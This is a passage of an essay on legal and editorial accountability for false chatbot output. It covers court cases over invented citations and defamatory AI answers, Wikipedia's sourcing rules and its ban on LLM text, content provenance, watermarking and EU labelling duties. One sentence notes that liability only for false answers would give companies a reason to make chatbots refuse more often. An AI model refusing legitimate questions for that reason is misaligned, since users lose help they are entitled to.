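d) Reasonable reliance. Moffatt believed the answer, and a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't.

e) Loss as a result. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at such short notice at the full price.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

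Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. That argument would also have excused it from liability for what its human staff said. Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The decision held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

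The chatbot's answer also linked to the page with the correct rule. Air Canada thought this helped its case, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The link therefore didn't make the customer responsible for checking the answer, at least when the same company provided both the answer and the source.

In a mailing-list post, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the private-law scholar Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The finding of negligence is the weakest part. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers, the tribunal member, more or less inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's poor excuses. A better-prepared airline might have shown that the chatbot got 9,990 of 10,000 test questions right, and the decision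 gives little idea of whether that would have been enough.

### The lawyer who checked the grammar

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline, and ChatGPT made some up. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing.

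In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they cited cases that a chatbot had invented. Castel wrote that there was nothing improper about using a reliable AI tool. He relied on Rule 11, which already covered every paper filed in a federal civil case. Whoever presents a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, which doesn't include invented cases, or in a reasonable argument for changing it.

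Castel had to find bad faith, not just an honest mistake, to impose this penalty, because he had raised the matter himself rather than at Avianca's request. Schwartz had looked for one of the cases, failed to find it and kept quiet. (He is also the lawyer in Magnus's example. ChatGPT assured him that the cases were real.) Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up soon after Avianca said it couldn't find the cases.

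LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT. He had read the filing for style and grammar without looking up any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel held that signing the filing without any inquiry was bad faith. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a court declined to punish a young lawyer who had relied on a client's signed but false statement that he owned shares. That lawyer had no reason to doubt the statement. A lawyer may therefore take some things on trust, but needs positive reasons to think that the cases in a filing exist, whether the list came from a colleague or a program.

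### Invented cases since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve lawyers. With a few exceptions, the database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits cases in which nobody noticed the invented material.

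The numbers have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had only 117 by late November, a rate of about 200 for the whole quarter, though later additions may raise that. Charlotin mainly credits better models, and doesn't think there were ever that many cases.

Britain has far fewer known cases. A barrister's tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would get the highest sentence and make a judge weep.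 The appeal judges said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, and they would presumably have objected just as much if he had asked a person to write it.

Filings that cite fewer invented cases aren't necessarily more accurate. Hicks points out that AI can cite a real case for something that isn't in it, which only a careful reader will catch. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though newer tools are probably better.

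In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and submitted a filing that attributed invented quotations to real cases. When someone pointed this out, he merely deleted the quotation marks, so his corrected filing still misdescribed what the cases said. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

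### Certificates for AI use

Some judges thought Rule 11 wasn't enough. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr reasoned that AI systems, unlike lawyers, swear no oath and so have no loyalty to the client, the law or the truth. This resembles Butlin and Viebahn's argument that a chatbot has nothing to lose, but the lawyer who signs the filing has sworn the oath and has a lot to lose.

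The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, proposed a similar certificate later that year and dropped it in June 2024. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings for accuracy and said that using AI would not excuse failing to do so.

The Mata case gives some support to the Fifth Circuit's view. LoDuca had already signed a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the contents of his filing were true. Someone who signs that without reading the cases will probably sign a certificate about AI too. A certificate may help more with lawyers who don't know that chatbots invent things, but there must be very few of those left. Disclosure also becomes less informative to a judge as AI use spreads. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of student interns at law firms said they had used AI at work this summer, so a box marked "AI used" would single out almost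 nobody.

One southern US state has instead changed its court rules to require filings to verify that the legal authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. As quoted, the rule applies equally to a case that a lawyer misremembers and one that a chatbot invents, so no one has to decide what counts as AI. It is stricter than requiring only a signature, and it also covers misquoted cases, which a check that the case exists would miss.

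### The radio host and the journalist

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. The summary included the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters, who wasn't involved in the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

He lost in May 2025 on three separate grounds, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as a statement of fact. OpenAI's website warned users that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people. ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had also indicated that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Riehl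 knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, found the accusation suspicious, and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. Judge Tracie Cason replied that this would be strict liability, under which a company pays for every error however careful it has been, and that no company could then operate a language model. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters didn't dispute this.

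Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Moffatt and Walters both had to prove negligence, but the lack of evidence about how each chatbot was built and tested counted against Air Canada and in favour of OpenAI. Whoever has to supply that evidence will often lose, because most customers can't get it and most companies would rather not publish it. Putting the burden on the company seems fairer, since the company has the test results.

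### What a warning is worth

Riehl's doubts and OpenAI's warnings both counted against Walters's claim, but in different ways. If Riehl didn't believe the accusation, it didn't harm Walters's reputation with him. The same would be true if a person had made the accusation and Riehl hadn't believed it, so this part of the decision gives the chatbot no special treatment.

The warnings are harder to justify when chatbots are compared with people. A columnist who accuses someone of embezzlement can't escape liability by printing "this column may contain errors" at the bottom of every page. The US Supreme Court held in 1990 that putting "in my opinion" in front of a factual accusation doesn't automatically protect the writer. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, notes that OpenAI is asking users to treat its chatbot's output as fiction rather than fact, much as the law treats a parody.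 That is close to Mallory's make-believe account of chatbots, but people who ask ChatGPT about a lawsuit generally want facts.

A general warning also can't help readers pick out false answers, because it appears under true ones too. ChatGPT's comments about the missing link and dates were much more useful because they applied to this particular answer. A court could reasonably give weight to specific warnings and very little to general ones.

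Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers it an open question whether courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight as people come to trust AI. It may become harder to argue that a reasonable user doesn't take the answers as fact. Goldman says that if general disclaimers were enough, defamation suits against AI companies would have no future.

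A court in Munich rejected a similar defence on 28 May 2026, when it held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had linked some companies to an alleged fraud scheme, as PPC Land reports in *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, reporting for the broadcaster DW, the judges answered that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that the court treated the overview as Google's own answer, rather than a list of search results, because it combined material from several pages into a structure that none of them had.

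The Munich court only ordered Google to stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts can issue such an order without finding that anyone was careless, so the question of fault that defeated Walters didn't prevent it. Google has said it will appeal.

### Defamation suits still going

American plaintiffs have since brought stronger claims than Walters's. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated search results stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers who had cancelled contracts said these results were the reason. If Wolf River can prove that, it will have readers who believed the statement and a measurable financial loss, both of which Walters lacked.

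James Keene, a former FBI operative, says that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence and once cited Wikipedia as the source. His complaint says that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim, so the overview would have failed a basic check against its source. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026), Keene added allegations that the false statements continued until late September, long after he had complained. These allegations are still unproven. They matter because a company that keeps publishing a claim after someone has shown it to be false can't easily call it an honest mistake.

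The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the case go ahead in July, mostly on ordinary defamation principles. Starbuck also claims, based on what the chatbot said, that Google deliberately built in a bias against him. Adams declined to rule out, before any evidence was in, that the chatbot could "review and understand its own programming". That gives the chatbot's statements too much credit, and a trial court would presumably want better evidence.

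### A duty to tell the truth

All these claims need somebody who has suffered a loss or a damaged reputation. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that much of the harm from chatbots doesn't take either form. It comes from what they call "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or one-sided information, without any intent to deceive. Each answer may do very little damage, but they think the errors will build up over time and degrade science, education and the shared facts that a democracy depends on.

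Suppose an airline's chatbot gives 5,000 customers a wrong answer about baggage, and each loses C$40 as a result. Their losses total C$200,000, but hardly anyone will spend C$125 in tribunal fees (the amount Moffatt paid) to try to get C$40 back. If a chatbot gives a million people a slightly wrong idea of how vaccines work, there may be no loss that anyone could sue over.

Wachter and colleagues looked for an existing duty in European law, including the AI Act and product liability rules, and found only limited, sector-specific ones. They propose a legal duty on developers to reduce careless speech and bring their models closer to the truth through open and democratic processes. They draw on the duties of scientists, teachers and librarians, and on a German case in which Google was liable for defamatory suggestions its search box generated automatically.

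This standard would be stricter than the law for ordinary speakers, since someone who confidently makes false claims about vaccines in a pub breaks no law. It would be much less unusual compared with the standards for teachers or reference librarians, and people increasingly ask chatbots what they used to ask a librarian.

One objection is that the duty would restrict speech. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Under the leading opinion, a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's output has the same protection, but its users have an interest in hearing it either way. Somebody would also have to decide what is true, which raises the danger of political capture that Evans and colleagues worried about. The duty is easier to defend if it covers how developers test their systems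 and show uncertainty, rather than individual statements. A regulator does not need an official view on every historical controversy to check whether a company measured its error rate on drug doses.

The other objection is cost. Cason's warning about strict liability applies to any duty that a company can meet only by never being wrong. A duty to take reasonable steps avoids this problem, but someone has to define which steps are reasonable. Goldman notes that if industry practice sets the standard, OpenAI will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not have the resources to. A company that is liable for false answers but not for refusals also has a reason to make its chatbot refuse more often.

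### Answering for a chatbot as for an employee

In the op-ed *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) calls on American courts to hold the companies accountable. Courts can partly do this without a special standard for machines. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work, even if it chose and trained them well. If Air Canada is liable for its chatbot in the same way, its customers have the same protection as if a clerk had misinformed them.

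This rule is harder to apply to a chatbot, which can't be careless in the way a clerk can. A court could ask, as Rivers did, whether the airline was careless in testing the chatbot. But an airline that had tested it thoroughly would then escape paying for a wrong answer, though it would have to pay for the same answer from a well-trained clerk who didn't bother to look up the policy. To treat the two alike, the court should ask whether a clerk who gave that answer would have been careless. A clerk who told a grieving customer that they could apply after the trip, with the correct rule one click away, would clearly have been careless.

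This works when an airline or a law firm has adopted the chatbot's words as its own, but not when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a question for herself. If she follows a wrong answer about her medication, no business or lawyer has adopted that answer, and the developer probably told her in its terms to verify it. Sparrow and Flenady's testimony gap then has a practical side, because nobody has vouched for the answer or will compensate her for the harm.

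It isn't unusual for nobody to answer for a false statement. A person who gets bad directions from a stranger, for example, usually has no legal claim. But a developer that charges a monthly fee and gives the same answer to a million people looks more like a professional adviser, and a duty of reasonable care would hold it to no higher standard than the law already applies to such advisers. The duty would be of little use against someone who runs a freely available model anonymously, because a court couldn't identify who should pay.

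## Wikipedia's rule that contested claims need a source

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, so no employer answers for their mistakes. Most use a username, and much of the content comes from people nobody could identify, so courts can do little if they write something false. Wikipedia deals with this by requiring editors to cite sources. It has applied this rule to human writers for more than twenty years, which provides some evidence of what a strict sourcing obligation achieves.

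### What an editor has to show

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires an inline citation, a reference attached to the text, for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must be reliable and directly support the claim. Suppose an editor writes that a lighthouse stands on the north side of a bay, that it opened in 1962, and that a former keeper took bribes from smugglers. The location probably needs no citation, because anyone can check a map. The date needs one once somebody challenges it. The accusation needs one from the start, and if the keeper is alive, editors should delete it immediately if it is unsourced.

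An editor who adds or restores a claim must provide a source for it. Another editor who doubts the claim can remove it without showing that it is wrong.

A reliable source is, roughly, a published one with a reputation for checking facts and no stake in the subject. Newspapers and academic books usually qualify, but personal blogs and other Wikipedia articles usually don't. Printed books and paywalled sources are allowed, as long as somebody could check them.

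The editor's own knowledge isn't enough. Suppose she is the keeper's daughter and remembers the opening day. Under Williamson's norm she can assert the date, and a court would let her testify to it because she was there. But in court she would swear an oath and face questions, whereas a reader of Wikipedia can't tell her from someone pretending to be her. A man who has never seen the lighthouse, however, can add the date from a local history book, even if he writes the sentence first and finds the book afterwards. The rule requires that readers be able to check the date, regardless of how the writer learned it.

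### Whose word the reader is taking

Philosophers often hold that people can rely on a speaker because of what the speaker knows. Goodwin, in *The Authority of Wikipedia*, points out that on this view nobody should believe Wikipedia, because nobody can assess what its anonymous contributors know. Magnus raised a similar worry in *On Trusting Wikipedia* (2009), arguing that the site frustrates the usual ways of judging a source. Goodwin answers that readers can trust the contributors' passion for the project, which the site's design makes visible. Passion is decent evidence that contributors put in effort, but people can also be passionate about things that aren't true.

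The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applied her work on groups to Wikipedia. She had argued that a group can testify in its own right, and that a hearer can have reasons to believe a group much as a reductionist has reasons to believe a person. An article could therefore be a collection of statements by individual editors or the testimony of Wikipedia itself. If one editor wrote the sentence about the lighthouse, another corrected the year and a third added the book, it is hard to say which of them is telling the reader anything. It makes more sense to say that Wikipedia is. The reader knows nothing about the three editors but can know the group's rules and how well it follows them.

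### How often the sources support the text

Wikipedia follows this rule imperfectly. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that in September 2025 more than 550,000 articles in English contained at least one statement that editors had marked "citation needed". That is roughly one article in thirteen. Readers can see from the tag that a claim lacks a source, but the claim stays up.

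A citation may also fail to support its claim. For *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), Walden, Ricci and colleagues split the sentences of 1,485 biographies into single claims. They had GPT-4o-mini compare each cited claim with its source, wherever the source was free to read online. In the part of the data they analysed, 26.5% of these claims had no support in the source.

Many readers stop after an article's introduction, which usually has no citations because it is supposed to summarize the rest. To check a claim there, a reader has to find the same claim further down and then open its source. Walden and colleagues found that 19.3% of claims in introductions had no support in the rest of the article. For more than 80%, they couldn't trace the claim to a source they could read.

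The true failure rate could be lower than 26.5%, because editors often put one citation at the end of a paragraph, and the support for a claim may be in a reference attached to a different sentence. It could also be higher, since the researchers left out sentences without citations and suspect that including those that need one would raise it. The human annotators in their pilot agreed with one another only moderately, and the model agreed with them about as well.

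For comparison, in tests by Onweller and colleagues, cited pages supported 77% of the best chatbot's claims. Different judges assessed different kinds of claims, so this doesn't show that the chatbot was better, but it gives no sign that Wikipedia's human editors did much better.

Finding the bad citations by hand would take a very long time. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, built a system called SIDE to help. It works like this:

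1. A neural network compares the claim with each passage of the cited page, much like the entailment checks for chatbots, and gives the page the score of its best passage.

2. A search engine looks for other pages that might support the claim, in a snapshot of 134 million.

3. The same network scores those pages, and if one of them beats the existing citation, SIDE suggests it to a human editor.

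SIDE learned to rank the pages that editors had cited above other search results, on the assumption that editors mostly choose well. Its training included no examples of failed citations.

Petroni and colleagues tested SIDE on a mixture of citations that editors had tagged as failing and citations from "featured" articles, the 0.09% of articles that editors consider the best. At a cautious setting, it caught 15 of every 100 failed citations and raised one or two false alarms, so about 90% of its alarms were right. It would probably raise more false alarms in ordinary articles, where even the good citations are less tidy. Many of the failed citations were easy to spot because they linked to a newspaper's home page instead of a particular story.

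For the 10% of citations that SIDE rated worst, people who didn't know which source was which preferred the one it suggested 70% of the time. They didn't agree with each other very well, and they saw only one passage from each source. Still, SIDE seems useful for deciding where volunteers should look first, as its designers intended.

### The ban on text from language models

In December 2025, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Many editors saw the guideline as a placeholder, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that an administrator, Chaotic Enby, said earlier proposals had failed because editors agreed that change was needed but found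 each text too vague or too rigid.

On 20 March 2026, editors of the English edition adopted a much broader rule, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to Quartz. The guideline bars editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite article content, because such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", which require verifiability and a neutral point of view and forbid original research. Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) had complained of invented sources and a promotional tone. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a further explanation, that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and "editors were being overwhelmed".

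The guideline has two exceptions. An editor can ask a model to suggest improvements to her own writing and accept some after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a slightly narrower version that allows only "basic copyedits". Editors can also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. Wikipedia's essay on large language models calls the guideline a "near-blanket ban".

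林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that the ban was still in force on 22 October. Administrators can delete a page without discussion if it has clear signs of machine generation, such as a chatbot's leftover reply to its user or references that don't exist. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough. Since September, the visual editor has also shown a warning to people who paste text from several popular chatbots, and it prompts them for a reason if they keep the text.

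Almost two-thirds of voters on the German Wikipedia backed a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The Korean Wikipedia has adopted a language-model tool called WikiVault, the subject of *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026).

### The same paragraph from two editors

Suppose two editors submit the same paragraph on the history of a lighthouse, with the same four references, all of which support it. One editor wrote it herself, and the other had Claude draft it and then read every source. Her paragraph can stay, but his breaks Wikipedia's guideline on AI-generated text, so the standard is asymmetric. More evidence wouldn't help him, since the guideline excludes his paragraph because of its origin.

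Wikipedia accepts some machine-written articles. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) notes that the site's first bot wrote articles from US census results, and that some language editions still rely heavily on generated articles. Unlike a language model, a census bot copies numbers from a known table into fixed sentences, so anyone with the table can check thousands of its articles in the same way.

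The stated reason for the ban is that text from language models often breaks the content policies. That reason doesn't apply to text that complies with them, as some machine-assisted text does. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia, found in 2025 that new editors' use of AI wasn't necessarily a problem, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Models have improved since then, but Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales still called their fabrications "very, very bad" in June (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

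Fabricated references are now less of a problem than real ones that don't support the text. 林 describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited real but off-topic German and French sources, the French one about a different creature. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the organization's technology chief, Sage Ross, grants that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but argues that they usually fail to match each claim with a source that supports it. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history, adds that when an AI detector flags a student's text, he can always find something in it that can't be verified.

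Wunsch's observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he could probably find an unsupported cited claim in human text too. If 26.5% of cited claims lack support, and failures are independent, a passage with ten cited claims has a 1 − 0.735^10, or about 95%, chance of containing at least one failure. Showing that machine text is worse would require checking both kinds of text in the same way.

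The argument from volunteers' time is stronger. Suppose a volunteer takes an hour to write a paragraph with ten claims, and a colleague takes 40 minutes to check it. With a language model, she could produce a similar paragraph every two minutes, and after an hour her colleagues would have 30 paragraphs to check, which would take them 20 hours. Someone who writes a paragraph by hand also has to read the sources, and so checks the claims while writing. With a model, she can skip that step and still formally meet her burden by giving every claim a citation, which leaves her colleagues to find out whether the sources support the claims.

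Ross also points out that editors used to judge how far to trust a contributor partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Editors can now infer very little about a contributor from a plausible paragraph, so they have to check more paragraphs.

A ban saves time only if editors can recognize machine text faster than they can check it. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* cites research in which heavy users of language models identified machine text correctly about 90% of the time. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 1,000 new articles, and a reviewer is right 90% of the time about both kinds. She tags 90 of the model's articles, but also 90 that people wrote. This is presumably why the guideline requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions, and recommends checking whether the text complies with the content policies. Editors therefore still have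 to open the sources, at least in doubtful cases.

The man who checked all of Claude's references will probably have no trouble, since nobody will notice he used it. The ban mostly affects people who paste without reading. A narrower rule could target them by requiring anyone who uses a model to quote the passage that supports each claim. A reviewer could then check a claim in perhaps 30 seconds instead of four minutes. But models can also supply quotations, including wrong ones, and a rule with conditions leads to more arguments about whether someone met them. For volunteers who are already overwhelmed, a blanket ban seems reasonable for now. It will be harder to defend if software can reliably check citations, because that would remove most of the burden.

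### Speakers nobody can assess

Wikipedia's rule suggests a reason for requiring sources that applies to anonymous editors and chatbots alike. A hearer can believe a claim because of what she knows about the speaker, or because of evidence she can examine without trusting the speaker. If she can't assess the speaker, she has only the evidence to go on, so the speaker should show it. Requiring a chatbot to cite sources would then hold it to a standard that human writers are already supposed to meet.

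The man at the harbour is a counterexample, because the traveller can't assess him either, yet nobody thinks he has to show her a timetable. But she can see that he is at the harbour, where people tend to know about ferries, and he has little reason to mislead her. An encyclopedia, by contrast, covers subjects on which most people are not competent, and it attracts people with something to sell. So a speaker whom the hearer can't assess seems obliged to give a source only when the hearer also can't assume that the speaker is competent and acting in good faith.

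Wikipedia requires citations only for quotations and for claims that people dispute or probably would dispute. A similar rule for chatbots would be much less strict than the test by Liu and colleagues, which required a citation for every factual statement. A chatbot would have to cite a source for a drug dose or an accusation, but not for the position of a lighthouse that is on every map.

The same rule would protect a chatbot's users less, however. A Wikipedia reader who finds that a source doesn't support the text can correct it for everyone who comes later. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, so nobody else is likely to check its sources if she doesn't.

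The main objection is that machines can write far more than people. Wikipedia's sourcing rule works because people write slowly enough for others to keep up, and a machine that can attach a reference to anything in seconds can follow the rule while making it useless. This is a good reason to add a requirement for machines, but the problem is the volume of unchecked text, so the requirement could apply to everyone who posts that fast. Wikipedia's bot policy already works roughly like this, since editing by hand is no excuse for careless edits made at high speed. Limiting each editor to five new paragraphs a day would stop most of the excess text and still allow a well-sourced paragraph from Claude, although people can get around the limit by opening more accounts.

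## Content Credentials and the EU duty to label AI output

Wikipedia's editors often have to guess whether a language model wrote a paragraph, because nothing in the text records it. To make this guessing unnecessary, technology companies have agreed on a way to attach a signed record of origin to a file, and an EU law now requires AI systems to mark what they generate. Such a record, usually called provenance, covers who or what made the content and what happened to it afterwards, but not whether it is true.

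### One photograph, from the camera to the screen

The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members. The standard's records are called Content Credentials. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) gives the example of someone taking a photograph with a camera that supports the standard. Suppose the photo shows a flooded street, and a newspaper crops it and publishes it on its website.

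1. The camera writes a set of statements about the photo, such as the camera's model, the location, and the fact that it created the picture rather than opening an existing file. C2PA calls these statements assertions.

2. The camera computes a hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the bytes of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. This ties the statements to this photo and no other.

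3. The camera lists the statements and signs the list with a private key, a secret number that it stores. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate attached to the record. An outside service can add a time-stamp. Without one, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires.

4. The newspaper's picture editor crops the photo, so the old hash no longer matches. Her software makes a new record with a new hash and signature, notes the crop, and keeps the camera's record as part of the history. She can delete a statement, such as the location of somebody's home, but the new record shows that she deleted something.

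5. Software on the reader's side recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. If nobody has altered the file or the record since the last signature, and the certificate was in force, the record is "valid". It is "trusted" only if the issuer is on the list.

The list matters because anyone can make a certificate and sign a file with it. According to C2PA (2025), organizations that issue certificates must meet its rules to get on its list, and companies that make cameras or editing software must show that their products meet its security requirements.

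Since 2024, C2PA's own list has covered certificates for hardware and software rather than for people, so the camera's maker vouches for the camera's statements. If the photographer types in a caption, the software can include it, but normally records it as a statement that the signer doesn't vouch for, so nobody vouches for it.

### When the record gets lost, and how text carries one

Social media platforms often resize uploaded pictures, which removes the record or breaks the hash. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online repository. Software can find the copy through an invisible watermark in the picture or through a fingerprint, a numerical summary of what the picture looks like. A fingerprint can also match a near-duplicate, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. These measures are all optional, and if nobody stored a copy, the newspaper's photo looks just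 like one that never had credentials.

Plain text is harder, because a text file has no separate place for a record. In February, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 of its standard, which added support for plain text. Version 2.4 offers three methods, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes. A web page can hold the record, or a link to it, in its header, and computer code can hold it in a comment. For other text, software converts the record into invisible characters and adds them at the end. Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, has 256 suitable ones, one for each possible value of a byte.

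Encypher, which sells text-marking services, says these characters survive copying and pasting. But copying only the first paragraph omits them, and after a spelling correction the text no longer matches the hash. Rephrasing the text removes any connection with the record.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive some changes that would destroy an attached record. In one well-known method for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to pick from the favoured half. A detector with the key then counts the favoured tokens. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 will be favoured by chance, and the probability of 130 or more is less than one in 50,000. But in a 20-token answer, the same proportion or more (at least 13 favoured tokens) would occur by chance about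 13% of the time, so the method works badly on the short factual answers people often want. The software also has little influence over the choice when only one token is right, as with a date. Google has its own watermark, SynthID, and in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) says the company has been working with OpenAI, Apple and others to promote trust across platforms.

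### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four separate obligations, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains. One concerns emotion recognition and biometric categorization. The rest bear on what machines tell people:

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that supply chatbots | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Companies that supply systems generating text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a machine-readable format | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
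| Organizations that publish deepfakes | Label them clearly | 2 August 2026 |
| Organizations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The later date for existing systems comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out both marking dates. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, notes that publishers don't have to label what they published earlier. The extra time for existing systems has run out. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

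A code of practice describes how companies can comply. Munch (2026) writes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew up the code. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. The code is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding. The European Commission reports that about 190 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had signed by the end of July. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text.

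Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a company can comply fully with the marking rule while readers learn nothing, because most of them can't access the detectors. Meta, by contrast, warned of labels "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days*. Both could be right, since the rules produce many invisible marks and may also produce too many visible labels.

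### The exemption for reviewed text

Suppose a local news site publishes an article about whether the tap water is safe after the flood. If a model wrote the article and nobody reviewed it, the site has to disclose this, but it doesn't have to disclose anything if a reporter wrote the same article from memory, also without review. The stricter rule for machines covers only the label of origin, and neither version needs a source.

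If an editor reviews the model's article and the publisher takes responsibility for it, the duty to disclose no longer applies. This fits Sparrow and Flenady's view that a person needs to vouch for a machine's output, and it gives readers somebody to hold responsible, as a lawyer's signature on a filing does. A lot depends on how good the review is. LoDuca reviewed the filing with the invented cases, but only for style and grammar.

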